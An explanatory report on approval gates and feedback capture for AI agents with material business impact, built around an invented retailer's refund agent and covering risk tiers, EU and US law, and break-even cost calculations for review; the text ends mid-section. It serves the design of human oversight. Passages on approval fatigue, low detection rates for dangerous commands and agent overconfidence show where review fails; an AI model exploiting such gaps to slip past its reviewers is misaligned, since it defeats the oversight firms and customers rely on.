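# Human approval points and feedback capture for AI actions with material business impact

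## What approval gates and feedback capture are

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Feedback capture means storing that decision, along with the agent's input and what happened afterwards, so that the firm can use the record to test or improve the agent. Firms install gates because they now let agents issue refunds, change records, write to customers and deploy code, and mistakes in some of those actions are expensive.

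Practitioners tend to call both approval gates and feedback capture "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a person supervises a machine to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. A business that puts a gate in front of its refund system takes on all three purposes, usually without having decided which matters most.

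### What an AI agent does

A chatbot's text changes nothing until someone acts on it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve the user's goal, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. The agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts the plan, repeating until the task is done or it needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes travel receipts by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and vendor, choosing a category and submitting the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

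A tool is a connection that lets the model do something in another system, such as write to a database or make a payment. Without one, the model can read a receipt but cannot file it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. An approval gate lowers the autonomy without changing the range. A very capable agent can therefore run with very little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out.

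Errors also have wider effects when an AI system can act. An agent that misreads a returns policy pays out money, whereas a chatbot would only give one customer a wrong answer, and the agent's later steps may build on the mistake. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much stock or too little.

### The refund agent

The example throughout this report is an invented retailer whose AI agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, drafts replies and proposes 1,000 refunds a week.

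| Size of refund | Proposals a week | Average amount | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | €40 | €36,000 |
| Medium | 90 | €400 | €36,000 |
| Large | 10 | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| All | 1,000 | €122 | €122,000 |

The ten large refunds are 1% of the proposals but about 41% of the money. Reviewing the 900 small ones would take most of a reviewer's week and cover less than a third of the money.

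### One full cycle

Suppose a customer buys two lamps for €400, finds they are the wrong colour and writes that one is on its way back. The agent reads the message, the order and the returns policy, then proposes to refund €400 to the customer's card and send the attached reply. A proposal is the exact action or text, with all its details, before anyone has reviewed it. "Refund the customer" would be too vague to count, because a reviewer could approve it and the agent could still pay the wrong sum.

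The software now pauses the task. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers who build agents on its platform, a single instruction in the code suspends the work, for months if necessary, without keeping the agent running. The programmer sets a time limit, which is seven days in the guide's expense-claim example. After that, the software can pass the request to a manager or reject it.

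The reviewer, who decides on the proposal, opens the request and notices that only one lamp is coming back. The reviewer changes €400 to €200, corrects the matching sentence in the reply and approves the result. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares agent products and finds that only some let the user edit an action before approving it. Others let the user attach comments, and some offer only "allow" and "deny". IMDA considers a plain yes or no sufficient for simple requests, such as access to a database, and recommends editing for more complex ones. With only "allow" and "deny", the reviewer could still have stopped the overpayment, but nobody reading the entry later would learn that €200 was the right figure.

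When the action runs, the payment system sends €200 and the customer receives the reply. The firm learns the outcome nine days later, when the warehouse opens the parcel and finds one lamp, which confirms the edit. If it had found two, the reviewer would have been wrong and the agent right, and the firm would want to know that too.

The last step is to store the decision. Cloudflare's sample code writes a row with the task's number, the decision, the name of the person who made it, the time and an optional reason. That is enough for an auditor who asks who approved a payment, but too little for feedback. The sample table accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so it has no proper place for the lamp edit, and it has no column for what the agent read, what it first proposed or what the warehouse found. A review record, the stored entry for one decision, needs all of these.

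### What makes an impact material

A material business impact is an effect on money, customers, contracts, records, systems or legal duties large enough that the firm would want a named person to answer for it. A €5,000 refund qualifies at most retailers because of the amount alone. Many other actions qualify mostly for reasons other than the amount.

Customer messages are one such case. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with an agent that emails people outside the firm, which cannot unsend the email. Messages and refund decisions also carry legal weight. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds a firm responsible for its AI agent's conduct just as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) puts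 the possible fine for breaking consumer law at up to 10% of worldwide turnover. One of its examples is a refund agent that sometimes overlooks the firm's extended returns policy. At the invented retailer, one such wrong refusal costs a customer €40. The same error repeated across the 900 small refunds is a compliance problem, even though no single refund looks material.

Contracts create other obligations. IMDA names entering into a contract or a sale as a change that a firm may not easily reverse, since the other party then has rights. An agent may also permanently delete data, disclose it to the wrong person, or introduce an error that nobody notices until much later.

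One faulty change to a production system, the live system that customers and staff depend on, can affect all of them at once. In March 2026, a six-hour outage of Amazon's main shopping site stopped customers from completing purchases and viewing their account details. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* relayed reports that an erroneous code deployment had caused the outage, that AI-assisted changes lay behind several recent incidents, and that such changes would now need senior approval. Amazon disputed much of this, telling Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Although the case is weak evidence about AI-written code, it is good evidence that deploying code to a large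 shop is a material action, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Before, during and after

A person can check an agent's work before, during or after an action. With approval, the agent can't act until a reviewer decides. With supervision, somebody watches the agent work and can interrupt it. In an audit, somebody examines completed actions, often only a sample of them. The retailer might hold every €5,000 refund for approval, have a team leader watch the live queue and halt the agent if it starts refunding the same order twice, and review a sample of last week's small refunds on Monday morning.

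Data & Society (2026), a research institute, examined oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that oversight at a single moment is not enough. Its account adds steering, which means setting the agent's task, constraints and permissions before work starts. Unlike approval, steering covers a whole class of actions in advance. Anthropic's Claude apps offer a simple form of steering in which the user marks each kind of action as always allowed, blocked or needing approval. For example, the agent may read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation.

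Some designs fall between approval and supervision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier for medium-risk actions in which the user gets a short window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. This resembles approval but works like supervision, because a payment goes through if the reviewer is away, whereas an approval gate would hold it.

People seem to move from approving each action towards supervising as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users in the study with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rise from roughly 5% of turns to 9%. The newsletter interprets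 this as a deliberate change of strategy, which is plausible for programmers, who can often inspect a change and undo it. The strategy transfers poorly to refunds, because a payment takes only a moment and there is little to interrupt.

Stepping in late can also fail to help customers. The Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a study of customer-service chats in which staff took over from an AI agent. Staff preserved the quality of service when the question was beyond the agent's abilities, though this took a little more time, but their intervention could fail altogether when the customer was already angry.

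Audits repair even less because they happen after the action. But they also cover actions that never went through a gate, and the auditor has no customer waiting. The CMA tells firms to do something close to this by having someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's refund exchanges.

### One gate, two purposes

The lamp edit kept €200 in the retailer's account and produced labelled data, meaning a case with the right answer attached. The label records that the correct amount for this message, order and policy is €200, not €400. Firms ordinarily pay people to write such labels, but at a gate they are a by-product of work that somebody has to do anyway.

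*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support staff labelled AI drafts while serving customers in the United States. For each case, they compared two drafts, recorded whether to adopt one and why, scored the documents behind the draft for relevance, and flagged any missing knowledge. A human expert and a language model then checked the labels against what the staff had done. The pilot gathered labels from more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 per person per day, and participants stayed roughly as productive as colleagues who labelled nothing. Updating the models took weeks, compared with three months under the earlier method of labelling separately in spreadsheets.

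These staff had hours to reply, though, and the authors doubted that the method would carry over to live chat. So they ran a second trial on about 2,000 cases, comparing labels made during the conversation with labels made after it. The timing made no real difference for most labels, but for missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% when staff flagged the gap immediately and 63.9% when they did so later. This is awkward because a note identifying the policy the AI lacked is among the most useful feedback a reviewer can give, and the best time to write it is while the customer is waiting.

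Rushed reviews weaken both the approval gate and the feedback it captures. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an alert overseer may scrutinise a plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may accept it because the explanation reads fluently. Approval fatigue is the usual name for the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests. Suppose the lamp reviewer had been rushing and clicked "approve". The retailer would lose €200, and the record would hold €400 as the correct answer. If the firm trains on that record, it teaches the agent to overpay. If it uses the record as a test, a better agent that proposes €200 fails. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training on approvals could favour confident, easily skimmed proposals, which would invite more quick approvals. They argue that this is a risk but do not demonstrate it in a working system. However, a busy reviewer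 is enough to put a wrong approval in the record.

Even an attentive reviewer must choose how much effort to spend on feedback. Rejecting a payment without explanation takes a second or two and protects the money, while correcting it and giving a reason takes longer and makes the payment no safer. Preventing losses and collecting feedback also call for reviewing different cases. To prevent losses, the retailer would send its reviewers the ten large refunds first. It would then collect ten labels a week, all about large refunds, and learn nothing from the gate about the 900 small ones.

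## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A firm has to list everything its agent can do before it can choose which actions need a person's approval. It then scores each action on how much harm an error would cause, how hard the error would be to undo, and whether a person can realistically review the action first. The law requires human oversight in a few fields, such as hiring, credit, and life and health insurance. For most other business actions, the firm has to decide for itself.

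### Listing the actions

The list of actions should come from the agent's tools and permissions, because a job description will leave things out. The retailer's agent can fairly be described as handling refunds, but its access to the payment system may also let it send money to a card that the customer never paid with, and its access to the customer database may let it delete an account. IMDA says an agent's range of actions depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can only read them or also change them. Some agents operate a computer directly, clicking and typing in a browser as a person would. Their tools reveal very little about what they might do, so the firm has to list whatever the agent's login allows.

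One tool often needs several rows in the table. A €40 refund to the card that paid for the order and a €5,000 refund to a bank account named in an email may use the same function of the payment system, but fraudsters have far more reason to attempt the €5,000 one.

Refusals also belong on the list. When the agent refuses a refund, no balance changes, so a list of system changes would not include the refusal, but the customer may still lose €40 that the retailer owes them.

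Before scoring the actions on its list, the firm should remove those the agent doesn't need to perform. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, and blocking a tool outright instead of instructing the agent not to use it. If the refund agent never needs to delete accounts, removing that permission is safer and takes less work than reviewing deletions. The list will still miss some actions, so the firm also needs a default for those. IMDA suggests denying them until an approval policy covers them.

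### Scoring each action

Severity is the harm a plausible error would do, whoever bears it. IMDA considers how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, and whether it touches systems outside the firm. It also helps to ask how often the agent could repeat the error before anyone noticed. If the agent misunderstands a rule that applies to every small refund, up to €36,000 a week is at stake.

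The firm should record what undoing an action would cost, who would have to do it, and how long it would take, not just whether it can be undone. Suppose the agent pays €400 for the lamps when the customer is owed €200. The accounts team can correct the ledger in a minute, but the extra €200 is on the customer's card. To recover it, the retailer has to ask, wait and perhaps write again, and at some point the staff time costs more than €200. If the agent had paid €200 too little, the retailer could send the rest. An overpayment and an underpayment of the same amount, made with the same tool, therefore get very different reversibility scores.

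An "undo" button restores only the firm's own records. Someone can delete both the meeting invitation and the external email in IMDA's comparison from the firm's systems. But a customer who has read "your refund is approved" may already have bought a replacement, and a correction sent an hour later won't reverse that purchase. Deleting a signed contract doesn't end the obligation, because the other party has to agree to release the firm and may want money for it. For each row, it helps to ask who outside the firm will have acted on the result by the time someone spots the error. The answer can change within a day, since a wrong delivery address is easy to fix only until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

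A person needs information, skill and time to review an action. A reviewer can't judge a refund without seeing the order. IMDA gives the example of employees who produce software by describing it to an AI and may lack the engineering knowledge to check the code. A high volume of actions, such as the 900 small refunds, can leave too little time for review. Even when a review seems feasible, reviewers may miss many errors, which a later section examines.

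The firm should not add the three scores together, because severity and reversibility describe how dangerous an action is, while feasibility determines which remedy the firm can use. A gate makes sense for a dangerous action that a person can review. If no one can review the action properly, a gate would give the firm false confidence, so the firm should narrow the action until someone can review it, or leave it to staff.

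None of the three scores measures how often the agent is wrong. IMDA defines risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and expects errors to be more likely when the agent plans its own steps, handles complex tasks, reads untrusted text from outside or works with other agents. Before launch the firm can only guess at the error rate, so starting from the possible harm is reasonable. Once the firm has real figures, it can calculate whether a review is worth its cost, as shown in the next section.

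### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The most detailed worked example in Singapore's framework comes from Dayos, which sells software for automating office work. The account is a useful description of a method, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because Dayos supplied it and the agent runs on Dayos's own product.

Dayos replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent that reads every request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

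| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act once the user who asked confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
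| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

In Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a designated reviewer audits a selection biweekly. Dayos plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

According to IMDA, errors in Tier 1 cause no lasting damage because every action in that tier is reversible. That is doubtful for password resets and access requests. If somebody impersonates an employee and obtains a reset, IT can change the password again in minutes, but the impostor may already have copied files. The confirmation step wouldn't help, because the impostor would be the person confirming. Dayos may well check identities first, though the published case doesn't mention it. The case also gives no error rates for any tier. Its main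 figures, a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees and a 45-day changeover, don't show whether actions are assigned to the right tiers.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, instead sorts actions by type. By default, its coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs approval to edit files, run commands or fetch content from the network. An approval to edit lasts for one session, while an approval for a command can be permanent within a project. One click may cover hundreds of later actions, so the action list should state how long each approval lasts. Users can loosen the defaults for a prototype with no access to live systems, and Tencent recommends stricter settings where the agent can reach secrets or production.

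A fixed list also misses ordinary actions in unusual circumstances. CodeBuddy can request approval again for a command the user has already approved if the new version looks suspicious, such as when a routine download of documentation also writes an unexpected file. IMDA wants approval for atypical behaviour in general, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The retailer could require a review of a third refund to the same customer within a week, even if each refund is only €40.

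### Sorting the refund agent's actions

The retailer's list might look like this after a first round of scoring.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Undoing it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Low, if the agent sees only that customer's data | Usually nothing to undo | No approval |
| Pay a small refund to the original card | About €40 | Customer must return the money; rarely worth pursuing | No approval; random audit |
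| Pay a medium refund to the original card | About €400 | Customer must return the money; may take weeks | Approval, for now |
| Pay a large refund to the original card | About €5,000 | May require legal action | Approval |
| Refuse a refund | Customer loses money owed; possible breach of consumer law | Retailer can pay later, if the customer complains | Same as paying that amount, plus a way to reach a person |
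| Promise something outside the returns policy | Depends on the promise | Customer may hold the retailer to it | Approval |
| Refund to a different card or account | The full amount, often through fraud | Recovery unlikely | Staff only |
| Delete a customer's account | Lost history and open orders | Slow, sometimes impossible | Permission removed |

The random audit is the Monday check of a random sample of the previous week's small refunds. The reply to the customer follows the same rules as the refund it accompanies, unless the reply promises something beyond that refund.

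If the agent pays all the refunds it proposes, these rules require a person to approve 100 refunds a week, 90 medium and ten large. Those approvals cover €86,000 of the €122,000, or about 70% of the money, with a tenth of the reviews needed to check every refund. The other €36,000 goes out as small refunds without prior approval, and a daily limit on their total would keep a repeated error from continuing all week.

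Small refunds are hard to reverse, so a rule based on reversibility alone would require approval for them too. IMDA's framework is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions that should need approval, which, taken literally, would cover all 1,000 refunds, but elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The retailer follows the second approach because the harm from one small error seems too low to justify 900 more reviews a week. Medium refunds are the hardest to decide, and their approval requirement is provisional until the retailer has worked out what the reviews cost and how much they save.

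### The EU AI Act

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance, while the EU AI Act is binding law. The Act's main human oversight duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, and they haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems in use before December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a firm that regularly rebuilds or retrains its agent shouldn't rely on this exemption.

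Most of the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex III* concerns fields such as policing, migration, education and critical infrastructure. The entries most likely to affect an ordinary company are:

- recruiting and selecting staff, including filtering applications
- decisions about promotion, dismissal and working terms, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance
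- judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for people's life and health insurance

Refunds aren't on the list, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. They place customer support about credit applications outside the credit category as long as the system doesn't assess creditworthiness. Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk group, because the classification depends on what the system is for. If several linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would judge them as one system. For example, if the retailer's refund agent shared work with an agent that decides who may pay in instalments, the combination could become high-risk. The guidelines are still a draft and, according to their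 general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), won't be binding.

The entry on workers could also affect the reviewers. If a retailer uses an AI system to evaluate how quickly and accurately its staff approve refunds, it is monitoring workers' performance, which is on the list even though refunds aren't. Counting the staff's errors in an ordinary spreadsheet wouldn't raise that problem.

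*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require someone to approve every action beforehand. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An approval gate is therefore one way to provide oversight under Article 14, and a firm could use other ways when the risk is lower.

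*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who can see each decision but needs a manager's permission to reject one would probably lack the necessary authority. The firm must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months in most cases.

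### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions about people that a firm bases solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. It covers all such decisions, not just those in listed uses. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) explains that there are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Firms relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

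The word "solely" makes the quality of the review a legal question. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that staff had checked the algorithm's decisions, but the court found those reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers) and treated the decisions as fully automated.

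An Austrian case had the opposite outcome. The public employment service used an algorithm to assess jobseekers' prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in 2020. In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban because advisers kept real authority over the decision and could override the algorithm, as PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports. Together, the two rulings suggest that a reviewer must consider the case and have the power to decide differently. An approval step where tired reviewers approve everything unread may fail that test, even if the records show who gave each approval and when.

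A firm also can't avoid Article 22 by calling the output a recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders "drew strongly" on, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ruling to concern service-providers using AI* (2024). An AI refund agent that marks customers as "probably dishonest" could raise the same question if staff nearly always follow the mark.

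On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for making fully automated decisions to suspend or remove drivers and for providing insufficient information about those decisions, according to Cripps' *Uber’s €825 million fine* (2026). Meelo, a vendor of identity checks, reports that Uber disputes the authority's decision and has announced an appeal.

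It is less clear whether Article 22 covers refused refunds, and none of these cases concerned one. Losing €40 is much less serious than losing access to one's income, but a customer who returns goods in time may have a legal right to the money, so the refusal arguably has a legal effect whatever the amount. The retailer could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but a court might reply that staff handled refunds adequately before the agent was introduced. Letting every refused customer ask for a person who can change the decision is an easy precaution, and it will reveal many of the wrong refusals.

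### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't require a person to make credit decisions, but a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them, whether a person or a model made the decision.

Federal securities law requires companies with registered securities to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. A written policy allowing the agent to pay refunds below a set amount could plausibly serve as general authorisation, so the law doesn't require a person to approve each payment. It does give these companies a reason to write the policy down and check that the agent follows it.

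California's rules resemble the European ones more closely. From 1 January 2027, regulations under the state's privacy law impose duties on covered businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. An ordinary shop refund isn't among the listed decisions. The duties include telling people about the technology and, with exceptions, letting them opt out. They apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

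### Actions that no oversight rule covers

None of these EU or US rules requires an online shop to have a person approve a routine supplier payment, a price change, a corrected stock figure or a code deployment. They also don't require approval of a refund that the agent pays in full, even one of €5,000, because the customer has nothing to contest. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it wouldn't help a company whose claim the agent refused. Other law, including contract and consumer law, still applies to all of these actions, and banks and other regulated firms may face further rules from their supervisors.

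The retailer's scores and its legal duties therefore point to different actions. Refusing a €40 refund comes closer to a legal duty of human involvement than paying out €5,000 does, although the retailer most wants to check the large payment. Code deployment can stop every sale in the shop for hours, but it needs a person's approval only if the retailer decides that it does.

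## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

The retailer can calculate whether to keep its provisional approval requirement for medium refunds. A review is worth its cost when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of staff time plus the cost of good proposals the reviewer mistakenly stops.

### Deriving the rule

The calculation needs six quantities:

- p, the probability that a proposal is bad
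- L, the loss if a bad proposal goes through
- d, the detection rate, meaning the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects
- c, the cost of one review
- f, the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly stops
- w, the cost of one such false rejection

Without a gate, the expected loss per proposal is p·L. With a gate, the firm pays c every time. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the bad proposals, which costs (1 − d)·p·L on average. Good proposals make up 1 − p of the total, and wrongly stopping some of them costs f(1 − p)w. The gate pays when these three costs add up to less than p·L. Subtracting (1 − d)·p·L from both sides leaves:

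d·p·L > c + f(1 − p)w

The left side is the loss that the average review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the rule simplifies to p > c/L. Factories have long used this version. Baudin (2017), who writes about manufacturing, traces it to the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, who divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. Inspecting every piece pays only if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a version for reviewers who leave some errors uncorrected. It has no separate term for false rejections, although it lists errors introduced during review as something a practical model may need to include.

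### The refund agent's break-even points

Suppose that 2% of the refund agent's proposals are bad and the company loses the full amount of each one. Suppose a review costs €3. Reviewers wrongly stop 5% of good refunds, and each of these mistakes costs €10 for the complaint and the extra work. The right side is then 3 + 0.05 × 0.98 × 10, or €3.49, whatever the size of the refund.

If reviewers catch 60% of bad refunds, the left side is 0.6 × 0.02 × L, which exceeds €3.49 once L is above about €291, so medium and large refunds need review. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, L must exceed about €1,283, so only large refunds need review.

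| Refund | Expected loss without a gate | Loss prevented if d = 0.6 | Loss prevented if d = 0.136 | Cost of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €0.80 | €0.48 | €0.11 | €3.49 |
| €400 | €8.00 | €4.80 | €1.09 | €3.49 |
| €5,000 | €100.00 | €60.00 | €13.60 | €3.49 |

The small and large refunds are easy to decide. A review costs €3, and even a perfect reviewer would prevent only €0.80 of expected loss on a €40 refund. On a €5,000 refund, even a very poor reviewer prevents more loss than the review costs. The decision on medium refunds depends on figures the retailer doesn't have yet. The medium gate saves money only if reviewers catch more than about 44% of bad proposals, and the result also depends on the typical error. If most errors are like the lamp overpayment, L is €200 and the gate loses money even at a 60% detection rate.

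The gate also causes more mistakes than it prevents. Of the 90 medium refunds in a week, about 1.8 are bad. The reviewers stop 1.1 of those, along with 4.4 good ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that handing cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. Here the agent alone is right 98% of the time, and the agent and reviewer together are right about 94%. Although the gate lowers accuracy, it is still worth having at a 60% detection rate, because a false rejection costs €10 and a bad medium refund costs €400.

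### Adding the cost of delay

A held refund keeps the customer waiting even if nothing is wrong with it, so the cost of that wait belongs on the right side of the rule. If waiting customers write in often enough to cost the retailer €1 per held refund, the break-even loss at a 60% detection rate rises from €291 to about €374. The medium gate would still be barely worth its cost, but it would not be if the delay cost more than €1.31 per held refund.

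Delay costs also change with the workload, because each case in a queue holds up the ones behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a review team in which the average wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That ratio is 1 at half capacity, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so a gate that adds little delay in a quiet month can add a lot in the week before Christmas. In this model, the best response to a longer queue is to review only riskier cases and spend less time on each. This is a concern because busy periods often bring harder cases too.

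Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, also find that the bar for review should rise with the backlog, and add that it should fall when the AI becomes less reliable. These adjustments conflict when the backlog grows and reliability falls at the same time. If volume and unreliability are too high together, no setting in their model keeps errors acceptable without the queue growing forever, and the firm needs more reviewers or less automation. Neither model is based on observations of a real review team.

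Delay can also make a review useless. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats an escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. A reviewer can easily miss the 30-second cancellation window described earlier. At an approval gate, a delay loses only goodwill and staff time.

### Where averages mislead

The retailer's average refund is €122. If it used that figure as L, a review with a 60% detection rate would prevent €1.46 in expected losses and cost €3.49, so the retailer would review nothing, not even the large refunds. Each class of action needs its own L, and preferably its own p and d.

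Rare, very large losses are harder to handle because the firm may never have seen one. Suppose the agent gets 200 large refunds right in a row. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* gives the usual approximation that, after n independent cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. Here that is 1.5%. The gate on large refunds is worth its cost as long as the error rate p is above roughly 0.12%. To show that p is lower than that, the retailer would need about 2,600 large refunds without an error, which would take five years at ten a week. Expected loss also treats a certain loss of €100 as equal to a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €1 million. A firm that €1 million would bankrupt has good reason to pay for the review even when it costs more than the expected loss it prevents.

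Correlated errors can concentrate losses in a few weeks without changing the average. An error rate of 2% on small refunds might mean 18 unrelated mistakes every week, or 49 weeks without errors followed by one in which the agent misreads a new returns policy and gets all 900 refunds wrong. Both patterns cost about €720 a week on average, but the second takes €36,000 at once. Correlation also changes the value of a review. A reviewer who catches the first of 900 identical errors can stop the rest, so that one review saves far more than €40. This is a good reason to audit a random sample of small refunds. But a reviewer who hasn't read the new policy may miss every error.

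Small errors add up even when they are unrelated. At 2%, the small refunds lose about €37,000 a year, as much as the medium ones. A gate on every small refund would still lose money, since it would cost €3,141 a week and prevent €432 in losses. But €37,000 would pay for some engineering time to find out what the agent keeps getting wrong.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow's reject rule, from a line of work that began in 1957, addresses this decision for a classifier that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to point out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clearly past the threshold.

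*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for agents built on language models. In the notation used here, the agent should act alone when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c/L. If a review costs €3 and the reviewer is perfect, the threshold is 92.5% for a €40 refund, 99.25% for a €400 refund and 99.94% for a €5,000 refund. A single confidence threshold for all refunds would therefore be wrong for most of them.

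Chow's rule doesn't account for who receives the case. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*, trains a model to hand over cases based partly on the person's strengths and weaknesses. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so it would normally pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide. *Predict Responsibly* proves that the older approach is equivalent to learning to defer when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

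*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that accounts for unequal error costs and limits each person's workload. The method can learn from data in which only one person decided each case, as in most firms' records. In fraud-detection tests it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated.

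Chow's simple rule can beat trained methods. Yu and colleagues compared it with several of them on predicting days when the Columbia River gets too warm for salmon. They treated a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as three. Measured in reviews, the average daily loss was 0.42 for Chow's rule, 0.57 for their own learned estimate of error risk, and more than one for each of two adapted learning-to-defer methods. The learned estimate was slightly better at ranking cases by risk, but the decision often depended on whether the risk was above or below 1%, which is hard to estimate from about 1,200 examples. A retailer that reviews 100 refunds a week would probably do well to start with Chow's rule.

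Learning to defer also assumes that the person decides independently. At an approval gate, the reviewer sees the agent's proposal first and may be swayed by it. A reviewer's accuracy when handling refunds alone is therefore a poor substitute for a measured detection rate for the agent's errors.

### Checking the agent's confidence against outcomes

Both approaches need a probability of error for each case, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how sure it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. One agent wrote each solution, and a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked.

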